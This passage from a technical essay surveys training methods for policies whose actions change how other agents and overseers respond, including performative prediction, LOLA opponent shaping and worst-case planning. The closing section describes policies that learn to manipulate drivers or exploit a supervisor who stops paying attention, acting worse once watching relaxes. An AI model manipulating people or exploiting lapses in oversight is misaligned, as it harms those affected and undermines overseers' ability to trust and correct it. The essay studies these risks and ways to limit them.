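ε limits how far the outcomes shift when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must have an upward curvature of at least γ in the parameters, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold, but at 0.9 the same reduction takes 66 rounds. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less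 than ½ and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

Convergence does not guarantee that the stable model is close to the optimal one, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Perdomo and colleagues show that for suitable losses, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ, but this bound can still allow very bad models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges but the only stable model is the worst one possible when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The fleet has the same problem, since retraining it on the latest traffic leads directly to always yielding.

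Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to policies that change both the rewards and the transitions between states. Their method penalizes a policy, with strength λ, for concentrating on a few states and actions. They prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if λ is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy. The proof requires very large penalties. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, λ would have to exceed about 2 million, which would far outweigh rewards between 0 and 1.

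Much smaller penalties worked in the experiments. The learner guided a character across a grid with dangerous squares, while a group of followers, each with a slightly wrong map, could overrule its moves by majority vote. These followers resemble overseers who adapt their interventions to the policy. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the followers responded more gradually to changes in the policy, but never when their behaviour changed abruptly. The learner also came closer to the stable policy when it collected more recordings per round, up to the maximum tested of 1,000.

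Real drivers take time to adapt to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) accounts for this delay, and one of its methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining, much like a block.

All these retraining methods are designed to find stable policies, so they wouldn't solve the fleet's problem. To find the optimal policy, the company has to measure how drivers respond and include that response in the gradient. If drivers' chance of leaving room rises by w for each unit of p, the derivative is −5 + 10w, as before. An overseer who scores single actions can supply the −5 by comparing holding with yielding, and the 10 by comparing merges with and without room. The company then only has to estimate w from traffic.

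Changing p by 0.1 and observing 5,000 merges before the change and 5,000 after drivers have adapted would estimate w with a standard error of about 0.1. A change of 0.01 would be less risky but would need 500,000 merges in each period for the same precision. One good estimate can guide many updates, while a block tests only one policy. But the estimate can also mislead the company. If every driver leaves room until p falls below 0.2, the company will measure no response at p = 0.8 and conclude that it is safe to yield more.

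### Differentiating through other agents' learning

If the other agents are learning algorithms, a policy can be trained on how it will affect their next update. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Suppose two agents have parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected returns V₁ and V₂. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, treats the other agent as fixed and follows the gradient of its own return. LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive and will take one gradient step of size η, and it maximises the return after that step:

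V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂)

For small steps, this adds a second term to the ordinary gradient:

∇₁V₁ + η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₂V₁ measures how the other agent's parameters affect the first agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's parameters affect the other agent's learning.

We can apply this to a driver who meets the car every day and leaves room with probability q. As in the earlier game, pushing in gains the driver 1 if the car yields and costs 4 if it holds. The driver's return therefore rises with q at a rate of 5p − 1, and the car earns 10q + 5(1 − p). The ordinary gradient for p is −5. Each unit of q is worth 10 to the car, and each unit of p adds 5 to the driver's incentive to leave room, so LOLA's gradient is

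−5 + η · 10 · 5 = −5 + 50η

If the driver learns with a step size η above 0.1, the car learns to hold more often. At η = 0.2, the gradient is +5, the same as the full derivative for drivers who respond to the policy.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other agent loses 3.

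| Pair of learners | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, in which each starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which develops a later version of the method, cites this as evidence that self-interested agents can learn socially optimal behaviour with the right learning rule.

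The advantage shrinks when an agent has to infer the other's policy from its behaviour. In one game, two neural networks collected coloured coins, and each lost points when the other took a coin of its colour. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies. LOLA also requires the other agent's reward function, so an overseer would have to score each merge for the driver as well as for the car. Each policy-gradient update in these experiments used 4,000 episodes.

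LOLA assumes a naive opponent, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape the other's learning without having to adapt themselves, and it tries to make the two agents' predictions consistent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to similar behaviour. Its remedy, according to *LOQA* (2024), is to mix LOLA with a more stable variant called look ahead, which has strong theoretical guarantees of convergence.

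Learning awareness might also help agents cooperate when they can't see each other's help. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards put two agents in a grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key for the second, but the second agent can't tell that the first has done so.

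In the basic task, agents trained with each of the tested algorithms opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their own door was open didn't help. When the agents could also see their own last action, simple policy-gradient agents learned to share the key, though their success was erratic, while agents trained with algorithms designed for teams still failed.

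Malenfant and Richards then added a correction to the policy gradient to account for how the shared reward changes with the other agent's policy. With longer training, agents reached fairly high success rates both with and without the correction, so its main benefit was more consistent success. The most consistent version of the correction used only the agent's own policy. Two versions of LOLA were less consistent than this version and had lower median overall success than the uncorrected agents.

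This is only weak evidence that predicting how other agents learn helps. The best correction ignored the other agent's policy, so it may have helped only by making training more stable. With this correction, the designer doesn't have to model the other agent, but someone has to divide the reward into individual and shared parts. Each of the longer runs took 26,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task, or about 830,000 in total.

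### Planning for the worst case

Sometimes a designer can't predict how others will respond and can't afford to find out by trial and error. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions under this kind of uncertainty. An agent keeps a set of possible models of the world without assigning probabilities to them, and values each policy by its worst result:

value of π = min over models M of E[ reward | π, M ]

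The agent chooses the policy with the highest value. When an observation rules out some outcomes, it records the value they contributed so that its later choices remain consistent with its original plan.

At the merge, suppose we know only that the share of drivers who respond to the fleet is between 20% and 80%.

| Policy | Reward if 20% respond | Reward if 80% respond | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
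| Always yield | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Hold half the time | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always hold | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

Holding half the time guarantees 7.5 for any true share within the range. The fleet can choose this policy without traffic data, but it gives up 1.5 per merge at either end of the range. The overseer has to supply the range as well as the rewards, and the guarantee fails if the true share lies outside that range.

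Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent of this kind. It chose the best policy in their version of Newcomb's problem, but they had given it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also tested it on two slot machines whose chances of paying out could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always plays the second machine, even if the first keeps paying more. A Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed chances equally likely would make the same choice.

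Another test shows more clearly when caution helps. One machine paid more often than the other, but in risky worlds it could cause a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that their world was risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent didn't.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
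| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Planning for the worst protected the agent when its belief was badly wrong, but gave no advantage when its belief was correct. In mostly safe worlds, it raised the median regret about a hundredfold. Neither slot-machine test included anyone who responded to the agent's policy, so the tests provide little evidence about how the method would learn among drivers.

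### Language models that meet copies of themselves

Copies of a language model share its parameters, so they respond to a training update immediately. In the experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against itself, we can separate this response from the direct effect. If the model cooperates with probability c, cooperating earns 2c − 1 on average and defecting earns 2c. The policy as a whole earns c, so

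dJ/dc = −1 + 2 = +1

The −1 is the loss from cooperating when the copy's behaviour stays the same, and the +2 comes from the copy also cooperating more often. The training compared answers within one group, and this comparison supplied only the −1.

A designer could instead compare groups of answers from slightly different versions of the model, which doesn't require waiting for anyone to adapt. In this game, a group's average payoff equals the share of its answers that cooperate, so a version that cooperates 80% of the time would beat one that cooperates 70% of the time. But detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 150 answers from each version, while the Kimi experiment formed its updates from groups of 16. A large model also has a vast number of possible variations. The experiment didn't test whether this method would be practical.

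### Influence and manipulation

If training rewards a policy for its effect on others, the policy may learn to manipulate them. The formulas don't distinguish a car that drivers respect because it reliably takes its turn from one that frightens them. The optimal coin forecaster already reports 90% when the true probability is 80%, because the exaggeration lowers its loss. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner, and in their prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA agent did better than its naive partner. The partner still did better than it would have against another naive learner, so influence can benefit both sides, though unequally.

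The overseer also responds to the policy's behavior. Suppose a supervisor watches the car closely for a month, then relaxes if nothing goes wrong. A fixed policy can still behave differently on day 31, and one that starts cutting people off then may score well because the supervisor has stopped paying attention. Waiting for everyone to adapt before scoring makes this problem worse. The company could have a new supervisor score the end of each block, but this only helps if the car can't influence the new supervisor too.

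One way to limit manipulation is to leave the policy's influence out of the gradient. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers a forecast p that changes the true probabilities to f(p). If training differentiates the whole score, including f(p), it leads to the performatively optimal forecast, which may be dishonest. Training can instead treat f(p) as constant during each update and recalculate it afterwards. The paper proves that the gradient in this second method is zero when a forecast matches the probabilities it brings about.

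This leads to the honest forecast of 76.7% for the coin. For the fleet, it leads to always yielding, as feedback on single actions did. The drivers still adapt to the fleet, but training no longer takes that influence into account.

MONA, which trains each action on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, also removes the incentive to influence others for later gain. However, the tests described earlier included no other learning agents. Under MONA, an overseer could still approve of holding because it teaches drivers to leave room. But the overseer would have to predict that effect, since waiting to observe it could bring back the incentive to manipulate.

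Other agents may be able to defend themselves against exploitation in a way that a commuter or a tired supervisor cannot. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with one that predicted LOLA's own updates, the predicting agent earned −1.17 and the LOLA agent earned −1.14, so both did worse than two LOLA agents together. This result covers only one game and one family of learning rules, and Foerster and colleagues leave open whether a more thorough search could exploit LOLA.

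With an explicit model of the response, a designer could credit the policy for how drivers adapt while treating the supervisor's attention as fixed. Block scores can't separate these effects because they combine all effects in one number. The designer would also have to decide which ways of influencing drivers are acceptable, and rule out intimidation even where it works. Foerster and colleagues' agents received credit for every effect on the other learner's next step, so their results don't show whether crediting only some effects would prevent manipulation.
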